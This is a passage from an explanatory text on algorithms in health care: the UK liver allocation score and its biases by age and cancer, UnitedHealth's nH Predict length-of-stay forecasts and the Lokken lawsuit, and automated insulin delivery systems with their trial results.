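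Later figures are more mixed. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, dated October 2025, reports that before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The pandemic temporarily closed several transplant centres, which makes these years hard to compare. One-year survival after transplant has not changed significantly.

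### Livers redirected to older patients

The scheme moved livers from younger patients to older ones. *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) examined why, using the records of 2,093 people whom the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh had assessed over two decades. Of these, 1,808 had complete data and were ill enough to qualify for the list. The researchers added artificial patients with similar characteristics and calculated each patient's score.

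Older and younger patients were equally ill, with a median of 56 in both groups on UKELD, the score based on blood tests that most centres used before 2018. But their benefit scores differed widely.

| Median prediction over five years | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Days alive after a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

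The two groups differ by 598 days without a transplant and by only 26 days with one, so almost all of the age gap comes from the waiting-list model. Most people survive five years after a transplant whatever their age, so the post-transplant curve hardly varies with age over that period. The score is close to a measure of need, much as the 2013 simulation suggested.

Some older patients with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list, could score high enough to make an offer likely, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. The American system and the Eurotransplant system, which several European countries share, did not favour either age group.

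If the 263 days are right, and older patients really die about three times as fast as younger ones with the same blood results, the score includes a risk that UKELD missed. If they are wrong, the score fails even by its own five-year standard. Attia and colleagues warn that short follow-up and biased waiting-list data might make the predictions inaccurate. The service's statisticians had a similar worry in 2021, when they found too little data beyond two years because few people are still waiting by then.

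Recipients' ages are better evidence of how the system treats younger patients than waiting times are. TechInformed, a technology news site, repeated a BBC report that younger people were waiting 156 days longer on average than people over 60. But Age Discrimination Info notes that younger patients also waited longer before 2018, and any system that puts urgent cases first will keep people waiting if they can survive the wait. On recipients' ages, NHS Blood and Transplant found a significant change in the age mix of people receiving livers from brain-dead donors, although the median age of adults joining the list was 55 before and has stayed between 54 and 56 since.

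Young adults can reach the top of the list for a donor liver, but many have to become much sicker first. The transplant service said that over three years 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score, each as the patient in the country who would benefit most. More than twice as many, 285, had received livers by other routes. The service was replying to Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, who had overstated the problem by telling the *Financial Times* in 2023 that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

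### Patients with liver cancer

The score treated cancer patients badly for a different reason. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) added cancer to the records of simulated patients with chronic liver disease. This lowered the patients' chance of an offer, because the score predicted that they would live longer without a transplant if they had cancer. The relative effect was 2.08 for a small cancer and 1.49 for a large one, where values above 1 mean longer survival.

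In practice, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. During the scheme's first three years, excluding the months when it was suspended during the pandemic, they were 58% more likely than other patients to leave the waiting list because they had died or deteriorated.

The designers had fitted one model to cancer patients and another to everyone else, and no single line of the formula rewarded cancer. But the two groups differed in other ways. In the original data, NHS Blood and Transplant recorded a median bilirubin of 21 among cancer patients and 57 among the rest, so the cancer patients' livers were generally working better. Only 4% of the cancer patients were in hospital, compared with 17% of the others. Few of the 660 people used to fit the cancer model would therefore have had badly failing livers. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the fault would not show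 up in either model's weights and could be found only by running patients through both models.

Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) disputed the criticism in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*, published in the *Lancet*. According to a reader's summary posted under Narayanan's essay, they argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That could justify making some cancer patients wait, but it doesn't explain why a tumour should make an otherwise identical patient live longer.

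### An objective followed correctly

Of the four possible sources of failure, the cancer problem came from the data and the models, and people could agree it was a mistake once they saw it. The dispute about age would continue even with perfect predictions, because George really would gain more than Maya in the next five years. The computer would be following its welfare objective exactly, but people would still disagree about whether that objective was right.

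The best defence of the scheme is that it evened out the death rate across age groups, as well as reducing deaths on the list in the short term. Anyone who thinks a 65-year-old's death matters as much as a 30-year-old's will see that as a gain in fairness. A lifetime horizon would tend to put older patients behind younger ones, and more older patients would probably die waiting. It would also count against people with other illnesses that shorten life, so it might not have helped Sarah Meredith, the 31-year-old at the centre of the *Financial Times* article, who has several genetic conditions, including cystic fibrosis.

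The objection is that equal death rates don't capture much of what younger patients lose. Maya loses more years if she dies, and if she survives she may spend her early thirties too ill to work or have children. Some patients in Trivedi's clinic also thought it unfair that people born with liver disease waited behind people whose drinking had caused theirs. That argument is much weaker, since plenty of older patients did nothing to cause their illness, and a doctor who tried to rank people by blame would soon have to guess.

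A longer horizon may favour younger patients less than the debate assumes. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation*, a study of American patients, estimated that people aged 50 to 69 gained almost as much from a transplant (6.3 years) as those aged 30 to 49 (6.4 years), while those aged 18 to 29 gained 4.9 years and those over 70 gained 3.7. The method counts years only up to a fixed point, so it also understates what the young gain over a lifetime.

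The law does not specify which horizon to use. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Offering Scheme Algorithms*, an official transparency record, quotes 2005 directions that require the service to consider the most effective use of organs, survival rates and equity, and either horizon could meet those requirements.

Public descriptions of the scheme are easier to fault. NHS Blood and Transplant says on its web page about the scheme's aims, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, that each liver goes to the patient who will benefit most and that the scheme should increase the life-years gained. A 30-year-old patient would naturally assume that this includes the years after 35. If the service mainly wants to prevent deaths in the near future, which is a respectable aim, it should describe the score that way so that people can debate the actual choice.

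### Where doctors still decide

Doctors decide whether to put someone forward for the list. If a patient falls outside the national criteria, the doctors can appeal to a panel of the seven transplant centres. The centre that makes the appeal cannot vote, and four of the other six must agree. A successful appeal puts the patient on the list but does not move them up it. From 2011 to 2020 the panel approved 128 of 149 appeals. Of the adults who then received a transplant, 90% were alive five years later, compared with about 83% of adults having a first planned transplant nationally. Some of that difference is likely because the appeal patients were carefully selected and fairly young, but the results do show that experts could find people the criteria had wrongly left out.

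Surgeons can also decline an offer, and often do. They have 45 minutes to weigh the risks of the liver against the risks of waiting for another. NHS Blood and Transplant counted 69 patients who had been first in line, or near it, for at least 11 livers each, and one who had received 34 offers. But a surgeon cannot take a liver offered for a named patient and give it to someone else on her own list.

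If enough surgeons decline, the liver goes onto a fast track, where a centre that accepts it may choose the recipient. In the first seven and a half years, centres transplanted 777 livers this way, compared with 2,389 that went to named patients through the score. A surgeon who wanted a liver for a different patient could in principle decline it and hope to get it back through the fast track, though another centre might take it first.

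Some groups bypass the score. People likely to die within days come first, in order of waiting time. A surgeon can override that order only after discussing it with the surgeons whose patients are ahead. Patients with variant syndromes, which are unusual conditions such as some inherited metabolic diseases, would often score badly because their illness harms them in ways the score doesn't measure. For each liver that reaches the ordinary list, the computer therefore runs a lottery that gives this group a 10% chance of receiving it, again in order of waiting time.

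Transplant centres have the most discretion over livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, because the centres choose which patient receives them. These livers carry a higher risk of failure, and NICE reports that surgeons transplanted only 309 of the 727 donated in the year to March 2025. Between 2009 and 2016, 34% of transplants for cancer patients used such livers, so centres could partly make up for a patient's low score.

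Patients have little say over their place. They can refuse a liver, and doctors must explain the risks and get their consent, but like Anna with her home-care tier, they cannot raise their score by refusing. The allocation policy refers to mechanisms for exceptional cases, but Meredith found that no doctor could override her score and that she could not appeal it. When she asked for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She eventually worked out how the score treated her age from a web calculator that the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team had built.

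The service has shown that it can do without the score. From 27 March to 9 July 2020, during the first wave of the pandemic, it let centres give a liver offered for a named patient to any of their patients. Arkansas had no such fallback when a court stopped the state from using its formula.

### Revisions and proposals

The transplant service recalculated the score on 4 October 2022, using records up to 2016. Its working group had started almost three years earlier, after the monitoring committee noticed that cancer patients were getting few offers. The old version treated every new patient without cancer as if they had joined the list in 2006, and the group found that the choice of year made a large difference to the predicted curve. It recommended using the most recent years and dropping factors that did not help to predict survival. The group used other registries and clinical judgement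 to extend the waiting-list curve beyond two years. Narayanan and colleagues credit the revision with correcting the bias against cancer patients, but the revised score kept the five-year cap.

Another odd result soon needed correcting. In the group's 2021 analysis, inpatients without cancer had about half the estimated risk of dying on the list that similar outpatients had. Hospital care may have protected them, or the statistical correction may not have fully allowed for how quickly inpatients got transplants. On 23 May 2023 the service set the weight for being in hospital to zero in the non-cancer models. The factor had passed the statistical test, but the committee sensibly refused to let it push sicker people down the list.

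The service has also changed the rules around the score. The lottery originally gave variant syndromes a 3% chance, which matched their share of new patients at the time, and the service has since raised it to 10%. Patients whose chronic liver disease suddenly becomes acute are now placed above the ordinary list. In September 2019 the service accidentally released an untested change along with new kidney and pancreas schemes. The change affected how many patients appeared as candidates for each liver, and staff removed it after eight days.

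Narayanan and colleagues suggest three remedies for the age gap. The first is better data. Someone who received a liver in 2006 could have twenty years of follow-up, so the original reason for stopping at five years is now weaker. The second is to adjust the ranking until the ages of recipients match what society considers fair. The lottery for variant syndromes already protects one group in roughly this way, but somebody would have to decide how many livers young adults should get and justify the number.

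The third remedy, which they like least, is to remove age from the formula. Maya and George would then score about the same if their other results matched. But if older patients do die sooner at the same level of illness, the score would underestimate George's risk of dying, and more people like him would die waiting.

The service could test all three remedies with the kind of simulation it used before the launch. The 2013 table gave only totals, but a new one could list deaths and life-years for each age group, so that patients and doctors could see how much older people would lose and young people would gain under each remedy.

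The share of livers allocated without the score may grow. NICE has recommended in draft guidance a technique that restores blood flow to the liver inside the donor's body after the heart stops. The transplant service estimates that wider use could allow about 150 more transplants a year. Under the present rules, doctors at the transplant centres would choose who received those livers.

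## Predicted discharge dates in US nursing-home insurance decisions

A program called nH Predict estimates how many days a patient will spend in a nursing home after leaving hospital. In a lawsuit, patients and their families say the US insurer UnitedHealth used the program to stop paying for care. UnitedHealth says the program helps staff plan and that doctors make the coverage decisions.

The patients are in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer keeps more when care costs less. A stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or therapy, cost traditional Medicare an average of $16,000 in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. Nursing homes have the opposite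 incentive, because traditional Medicare pays them by the day. AHIP, the insurers' association, defends its members by pointing to wide variations in the cost and quality of this care, according to the trade journalist Patrick Connole. Some people do stay longer than they need to, and an insurer that never refused coverage would pay for those extra days.

### What the program predicts

The program belongs to naviHealth, which began managing nursing-home stays for UnitedHealth in July 2019 and became part of the group in May 2020. The program compares a new patient with a database of about six million earlier patients, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses*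 (2026), it reports the patient's expected length of stay, likely gains in function, how much therapy and help at home they may need, their risk of returning to hospital, and where similar patients went next.

Suppose Rosa, who is 82, enters a nursing home after a hip operation. The program finds ten earlier patients like her, who stayed for 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 19, 22, 26 and 35 days. The average is 18 days, which a simple program would use as Rosa's forecast. The real calculation is presumably more elaborate. Her daughter can make good use of the forecast to plan roughly when to fit a handrail and arrange help at home.

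The 18-day average would be a bad end date. Four of the ten earlier patients stayed longer than that, and an 18-day limit would have cut their care by 30 days in total, 17 of them from one person. It would also have lowered the group's average stay to 15 days. If the program then learned from these shortened stays, it would forecast 15 days for the next patient like Rosa, and a 15-day limit would lower the average again, to 13.6. Something like this could happen with nH Predict if its database includes stays that insurers cut short. Idaho's formula had a similar weakness, since it used past Medicaid spending as a measure of what people needed.

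Medicare's own test for coverage is whether the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only in such a facility. The test doesn't mention other patients. A forecast of 18 days estimates when Rosa will stop meeting it. By day 18 a therapist can examine her, so the forecast adds little.

### How a forecast can become a target

In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth managers had told staff to keep patients' stays close to the forecast length. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's account of that report, internal documents set a 2023 goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, and employees who missed it risked discipline. These claims come from journalists' reporting on company documents, and no court has yet ruled on them.

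For Rosa, 1% of 18 days is about four hours, so the goal makes sense only across a whole caseload. A coordinator with 100 patients like her would have a forecast total of 1,800 days and a margin of 18. One patient who needed 35 days would use 17 days of that margin. After that, another long stay would exceed the margin unless somebody else went home early.

Managers would normally judge a forecast by how often patients leave near the predicted day. Once staff treat that day as a target and work to meet it, a close match no longer shows that the program correctly estimated how long patients needed care.

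### The company's account

UnitedHealth Group describes a process with two kinds of clinician. About 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals) work with patients and facilities, and about 1,500 of them follow people already in a nursing home. Coordinators can approve more care but cannot refuse it. Doubtful cases go to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who review the patient's records and decide whether the case meets Medicare's test. The company says these doctors do not rely on nH Predict.

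On paper, this protects patients, because one coordinator can extend Rosa's stay alone but needs a doctor as well to end it. The Australian assessors who had to accept the software's level had less authority.

But the company also says that coordinators use the forecast to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still needs care, though they have the final say on the dates. So the forecast can influence when someone first asks whether Rosa should leave. If the coordinator is also working to a target, she has a reason to send Rosa's file to a doctor around day 18 instead of approving another week herself. The doctor may never see the forecast and may judge the file honestly, but the forecast would still have influenced which files reached him and when. Doctors will refuse some borderline patients at each review, so earlier and more frequent referrals mean more refusals. The company's statement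 that doctors make every denial and STAT's account of the target could therefore both be true.

### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. The complaint filed by his estate and others in November 2023 says that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation before the algorithm determined that his rehabilitation was complete, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group accepts that the hospital admitted him that May, that his records show the fractures, that he had physical therapy in early July, and that someone appealed on his behalf. It also accepts that his plan did not cover the care he received after the denial, but it denies almost all of the complaint's claims about the program.

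Like any patient, Lokken could refuse to leave the nursing home, but he could not refuse the insurer's decision to stop paying. The named families spent a total of about $220,000, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. A family without savings would have had to take Lokken home.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them (The Minnesota Star Tribune, *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025). He kept two contract claims, which concern whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

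The court therefore has to decide whether doctors or a program made the decisions, which is a narrower question than most of the publicity suggests. It won't decide whether Lokken needed another month of therapy. UnitedHealth could win if doctors made every decision, even if many of the decisions were bad, and it could lose if a program made them, even if they were mostly right. A verdict would therefore be little evidence of how accurate nH Predict is.

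### What the company has to disclose

In *Order* (2026), signed on 9 March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota settled a dispute about which documents the plaintiffs may see.

| Subject | The company must disclose | It need not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The program | How it works, what it was for, who developed it, and whether the aim was to replace doctors' decisions | Source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
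| Handling of claims | Policies and training for nursing-home claims since January 2017 | Policies for rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Discipline of other naviHealth employees |
| Money | Savings it expected on post-acute care from buying naviHealth | The group's overall value, revenue and profit |
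| Oversight | Papers and members of its AI Review Board, and government investigations of AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |

The company must also name the coordinators and medical directors involved in ending coverage for 300 members of the proposed class. It had told the court that naming everyone would mean listing thousands of people.

The staff records matter most for STAT's account, because they should show whether managers set the 1% goal and punished anyone for missing it. Losing the source code probably hurts the plaintiffs less than it seems, since nobody needs to rerun the program to find out whether people followed its forecasts. If the plaintiffs can get the forecasts for those 300 patients, they can compare each predicted date with the day coverage stopped. If the forecasts were accurate, some stays would end near the predicted day even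 if nobody acted on them, so the best comparison would be with similar patients in traditional Medicare, whose stays naviHealth coordinators did not manage.

Elkins was ruling on relevance. She wrote that whether UnitedHealth uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions is a question for later in the case, so the order is not a finding against the company.

The deadlines have since moved several times. Hilton (2026), in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, reported the first extension, and in May Elkins gave the company until 20 May to finish producing the discipline records. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, then set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the plaintiffs' request to represent a class and a date of about 6 December 2027 for the case to be ready for trial. Those dates may also change, since on 1 September, according to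 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026), she extended the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and asked both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines.

At the same hearing she let the company add a defence called the filed-rate doctrine, which broadly bars lawsuits that challenge a price a regulator has accepted. The plaintiffs argue, among other things, that members overpaid for plans that did not work as promised, and this defence could defeat that argument without anyone deciding what nH Predict did. Georgetown Law's list of filings, which runs to 18 September 2026, includes no ruling on the class or the merits.

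### Denials before and after naviHealth

In October 2024, the Democratic staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published figures from UnitedHealth's records. The company had refused 10.9% of requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its refusal rate for skilled nursing facilities was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019.

The Minnesota court's March order cites the report as confirming that denials more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing is correct, but UnitedHealth had handed the work to a contractor that brought its own staff and procedures as well as the forecasting program. The Senate figures also count requests for approval, most of which come before the patient enters a facility, whereas Lokken's complaint is that the company stopped paying partway through a stay. UnitedHealth says its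 doctors have never relied on nH Predict to refuse such a request.

Later figures make it harder to blame the program alone. *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* (Becker's) reports that naviHealth refused 73% of requests for long-term hospitals and 68% of those for rehabilitation hospitals. The company says it doesn't use nH Predict for either, and Elkins accepted its evidence. An insurer's contractor can evidently refuse most of what doctors ask for without a length-of-stay forecast, and banning the forecast would not affect those refusals. Some of them may have been right, since these hospitals are expensive and a nursing home is enough for many patients.

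### Why reversals on appeal are not an error rate

The lawsuit's best-known number, a "90% error rate", comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

Federal investigators have better figures, but for decisions about whether to approve admission to a skilled nursing facility. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general, covers admission requests to 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers refused 12% of requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. The reversal rate for appealed refusals by naviHealth was 97%.

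The table shows what each set of numbers would mean for 10,000 denials, supposing that every appeal reached the right answer.

| | Lawsuit's allegation | Inspector general |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 20 | 1,800 |
| Reversed | 18 | 1,710 |
| Never appealed | 9,980 | 8,200 |
| Wrong, if all the others were right | 0.18% | 17.1% |
| Wrong, if all the others were wrong | 99.98% | 99.1% |

So few people appealed that the plaintiffs' figures are compatible with almost any error rate. If the appeals were decided correctly, the inspector general's figures rule out a very low error rate, but little else. As in Idaho and Australia, the people who challenge a decision are not a random sample, and nobody knows how strong the cases that weren't appealed were.

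An insurer may reverse a decision because the appeal brings records it hadn't seen or because the dispute costs more than it saves, so a reversal doesn't always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake. Reversal rates also depend on the service and the insurer. The rate was 36% for long-term hospitals, and AHA, the hospitals' association, notes that it ranged from 14% to 86% for rehabilitation hospitals. An insurer with a low rate may have made better initial decisions or may be less willing to give way on appeal.

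HHS OIG concluded that some patients had initially been refused care they needed and that the denials nobody appealed were a cause for concern. LeadingAge goes further in *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, calling the initial decisions "often wrong". LeadingAge represents providers of this care, who lose income when an insurer denies coverage. Its claim may well be right, but the appeals alone don't establish it.

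Becker's reports that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing-facility denials. A company that reverses almost every denial on appeal is either denying requests without the records it needs or applying a different test to people who appeal than to everyone else. Neither practice can be attributed to nH Predict, because the company says coordinators stopped using it for admission requests in May 2023, a year before the inspector general's data.

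The error rate can be measured by reviewing a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone appealed them, as the inspector general had done before. For a 2022 report, doctors and coverage experts reviewed such a sample from one week in June 2019 and found that 13% of the refused requests for approval met Medicare's rules. The sample covered many kinds of care, so the rate may be different for nursing homes, and especially for stays that naviHealth ended early. Reviewing a few hundred of those stays in the same way would give the error rate that both sides now argue about using appeal statistics.

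### Rules that require a human decision

Medicare now has rules that address this problem. Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to judge medical necessity from the patient's own history, the treating doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. A physician or another professional with suitable expertise must review any refusal on medical grounds. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) told insurers that they may use software to help predict a length of stay, but may not end care on the prediction alone. They must reassess the patient before giving notice that care will end.

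An auditor can check much of this from Rosa's file, which should show if nobody reassessed her before the notice went out. But if a doctor spent four minutes reassessing her and wrote that she could continue therapy at home, the file would have a date, a reason and a signature. It would look much the same whether he reached that view freely or was behind on his quota.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, has the same difficulty. Only a physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may refuse care as medically unnecessary. Software may not rely solely on group data or replace a clinician's judgement, and regulators may inspect it. The Act bars insurers from letting a program issue refusals by itself, but UnitedHealth says its doctors already make every refusal, so by its account the Act would change nothing. The Act also probably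 doesn't protect Medicare Advantage members, because federal law overrides most state rules on their plans, as it overrode most of the claims in Lokken.

Other states have tried different wording. A Texas law passed in 2025 forbids insurers' reviewers to use an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly". The word "partly" is useful because a regulator could argue that a forecast which sends a file to the doctor has played some part in the result. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to use independent judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. This describes the right behaviour, but an inspector would find it hard to check without watching the doctor work. Maryland requires insurers to report whether they used AI in their refusals, but an insurer that regards its program as a planning aid can presumably answer no.

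A doctor's signature on a refusal may be weak evidence that the doctor reviewed the case. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that the complaint in a separate lawsuit, against the insurer Cigna, alleges that a system called PxDx let doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, a doctor signed every refusal but can't have read any of the files. *Minute Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs in that case until 15 October 2026 to ask for class status. A log of how long each file was open would reveal decisions made in a second, but it would be less useful for judging a four-minute review, which might be long enough for a clear case.

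Staff can face a daily quota of files or a target tied to the forecast. A quota leaves too little time to read each file, which a time log can show. It should cause both wrongful approvals and wrongful denials, although a tired doctor may also be more prone to automation bias. A target tied to the forecast rewards a particular answer, so its mistakes should fall mostly on patients who recover slowly. A time log would not show this problem, because a doctor or coordinator could spend an hour on Rosa's file and still have a reason to send her home.

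The right statistics could reveal the second kind. Starting in 2026, new federal rules require insurers to publish yearly totals of requests approved, refused and approved after appeal. Such totals can hide a bad contractor among good ones. HHS OIG found that naviHealth refused 14% of nursing-facility requests, compared with 11% where insurers handled requests themselves and 9% at other contractors. OIG asked CMS to collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed. Even that data would not cover Lokken's complaint unless it included care that an insurer first approved and later stopped.

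Since January 2026, the federal Medicare agency, CMS, has been testing a similar system in six states, using AI tools for approving a limited set of services in traditional Medicare. Only a licensed clinician can refuse approval, but the companies that run the tools receive a share of the money they save. CMS could check the refusals by having doctors with no stake in the savings review a random sample.

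Regulators could also ask for the care coordinators' performance targets. The targets of 2,000 coordinators are easier to read than a forecasting model, and an inspector who found a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days would not need to know how the program predicted them. The Lokken plaintiffs needed more than two years and a court order to get that kind of record.

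## Automated insulin delivery, where the patient supervises the machine

In the insurance cases, patients could neither correct a forecast nor stop anyone from acting on it. People who wear an automated insulin pump operate it themselves, so they can change its settings, take over the dosing or switch it off at any hour without asking anyone, as long as they are awake and thinking clearly.

People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, the hormone that moves sugar (glucose) from the blood into the body's cells, so they have to replace it for life. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, which damages the eyes and nerves over years. If insulin stops altogether, the person can soon develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can leave a person confused or unconscious.

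### One turn of the loop

An automated insulin delivery system is a closed loop in which a sensor under the skin estimates the person's glucose, a program calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. According to the review *Closed-loop therapy*, the approved systems adjust the dose every 5 to 10 minutes. They are hybrids because they change the background insulin automatically but rely on the user to enter meals.

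One common type of program, called model predictive control, forecasts where glucose will go under different doses and picks the dose with the lowest cost. A much simplified version of that cost is:

cost = (forecast glucose − target)² + λ × (new dose − last dose)²

Squaring the distance from the target makes large misses count far more than small ones. The rest of the formula penalises abrupt changes in dose, and the designers set the weight of that penalty, λ (lambda).

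Suppose Lena's sensor gives a steady reading of 200 mg/dL. Her target is 110, and one unit of insulin eventually lowers her glucose by 40. Besides her usual background supply, she still has 1.5 units from earlier doses at work in her body, which will bring her down by 60, to 140. Her last extra dose was 0.1 units, and λ is 3,600. (The figures are invented, and no real program is this simple.)

| Extra dose (units) | Forecast (mg/dL) | Penalty for distance | Penalty for change | Total cost |
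|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 900 | 36 | 936 |
| 0.1 | 136 | 676 | 0 | 676 |
| 0.3 | 128 | 324 | 144 | 468 |
| 0.75 | 110 | 0 | 1,521 | 1,521 |

The dose with the lowest penalty is 0.3 units, less than half of what would bring Lena's forecast to exactly 110. Suppose the maker also allows no more than 1.7 units of extra insulin to be active at once. Lena already has 1.5, so the pump gives her only 0.2. Five minutes later, the sensor takes a new reading, some of the active insulin has taken effect, and the program repeats the calculation.

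The program has to count active insulin because a dose takes hours to finish working. If it used only the reading of 200, it would give 90 ÷ 40 = 2.25 units. Together with the 1.5 units still active, that dose would lower Lena's glucose to 50, which is dangerously low.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) is non-binding guidance on devices that measure the body and adjust treatment by themselves, including insulin pumps, ventilators and anaesthesia machines. It recommends that makers consider limits on how fast the dose changes and on the amount of drug the body has not yet responded to.

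Lena's formula treats 70 and 150 as equally bad because both are 40 away from her target, though she would probably feel fine at 150 and is on the edge of hypoglycaemia at 70. A designer can penalise low forecasts more heavily or make the whole program more cautious, but then she will spend more time with high glucose. Before she bought the pump, somebody decided how many extra hours at 190 are worth one fewer night-time low, which is a judgement about her welfare.

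### What the trials measured

Researchers usually judge these systems by time in range, the share of the day when the sensor reads between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L). Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019), in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, compared Control-IQ, a program made by the US company Tandem, with a sensor-augmented pump, which shows the readings but leaves the dosing to the user. ACP's *Closed-loop system offers better control than pump with sensor, six-month trial finds* (2019) reports that the researchers recruited participants at seven US university centres and randomly assigned two people to automation for every one in the comparison group.

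In the CREATE trial, published as *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*, Burnside, Lewis and colleagues (2022) made the same comparison for a free program whose code anyone can read and change. In *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes*, Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues (2025) then tested an updated Control-IQ in people with type 2 diabetes, whose bodies usually still make some insulin but respond to it poorly.

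| Trial | People | Length | Time in range with automation | Time in range without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 168 with type 1, aged 14 and over | 6 months | 61% to 71% | 59% to 59% |
| Burnside and colleagues | 97 with type 1, aged 7 to 70 | 24 weeks | 61.2% to 71.2% | 57.7% to 54.5% |
| Kudva and colleagues | 319 adults with type 2 | 13 weeks | 48% to 64% | 51% to 52% |

Both type 1 trials found that time in range rose by about ten percentage points with automation, or 2 hours and 24 minutes a day. The adjusted difference between groups in CREATE was larger, at 14 points, partly because time in range fell in the comparison group. Nobody in CREATE had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis, though two people left the automated group because of connection problems. *New closed-loop insulin systems* notes that every participant finished the 2019 trial. *Daytime and nighttime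 glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, a later analysis of seven Control-IQ trials, found an average gain of 11.75 points but no significant reduction in daytime lows.

The type 2 result is harder to interpret. ACP's *In insulin-treated T2D, automated insulin delivery reduced HbA1c without increasing hypoglycemic events* (2025) notes that 96% of the participants had been injecting their insulin. Most of the automated group therefore got a pump and a program at the same time, and the trial, which Tandem funded, can't separate their effects. The automated group also gained an average of 2.4 kg, compared with 0.9 kg in the other group. The commentary suggests that they may have eaten less carefully, or lost fewer calories as sugar in their urine. Weight matters a good deal in type 2 diabetes, but a program that adjusts insulin only by glucose doesn't take it into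 account.

Time in range counts an hour at 185 the same as an hour at 350, and it is a proxy for what patients want, which is to keep their sight and the feeling in their feet. The trials were too short to show whether automation helps them do that, but they did find lower HbA1c, a blood test result that reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months and that doctors use to judge the risk of complications. In the type 2 trial, HbA1c fell by 0.9 percentage points with automation and 0.3 without.

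### Leaving out the meal entry

Hybrid systems need their users to estimate and enter the carbohydrate in each meal. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a 2026 review, reports that people often misjudge the amount or forget to enter it, which worsens their glucose control after eating. A fully closed loop needs no entry, but it detects a meal only once glucose has begun to rise, and the insulin it then gives takes time to work.

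In type 2 diabetes the results look good. *Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery* (Di Molfetta, Di Gioia and colleagues, 2026) combined nine trials with a total of 714 adults. Compared with other treatment, fully closed loops added about 23 percentage points of time in range, and hybrid loops, in which patients enter their meals, added about 13. These figures come from different trials with different patients, some of them in hospital, so they don't show that entering meals makes the results worse. The reviewers also rated the certainty of the evidence for the overall gain as low.

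*Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in which 26 people on dialysis, with an average age of 68, spent 20 days on a fully closed loop and 20 days on conventional treatment. Their glucose was in the target range 52.8% of the time with the closed loop and 37.7% with conventional treatment. Most said they spent less time managing their diabetes with the closed loop. The only episode of severe hypoglycaemia during the closed-loop period occurred while the program was not operating.

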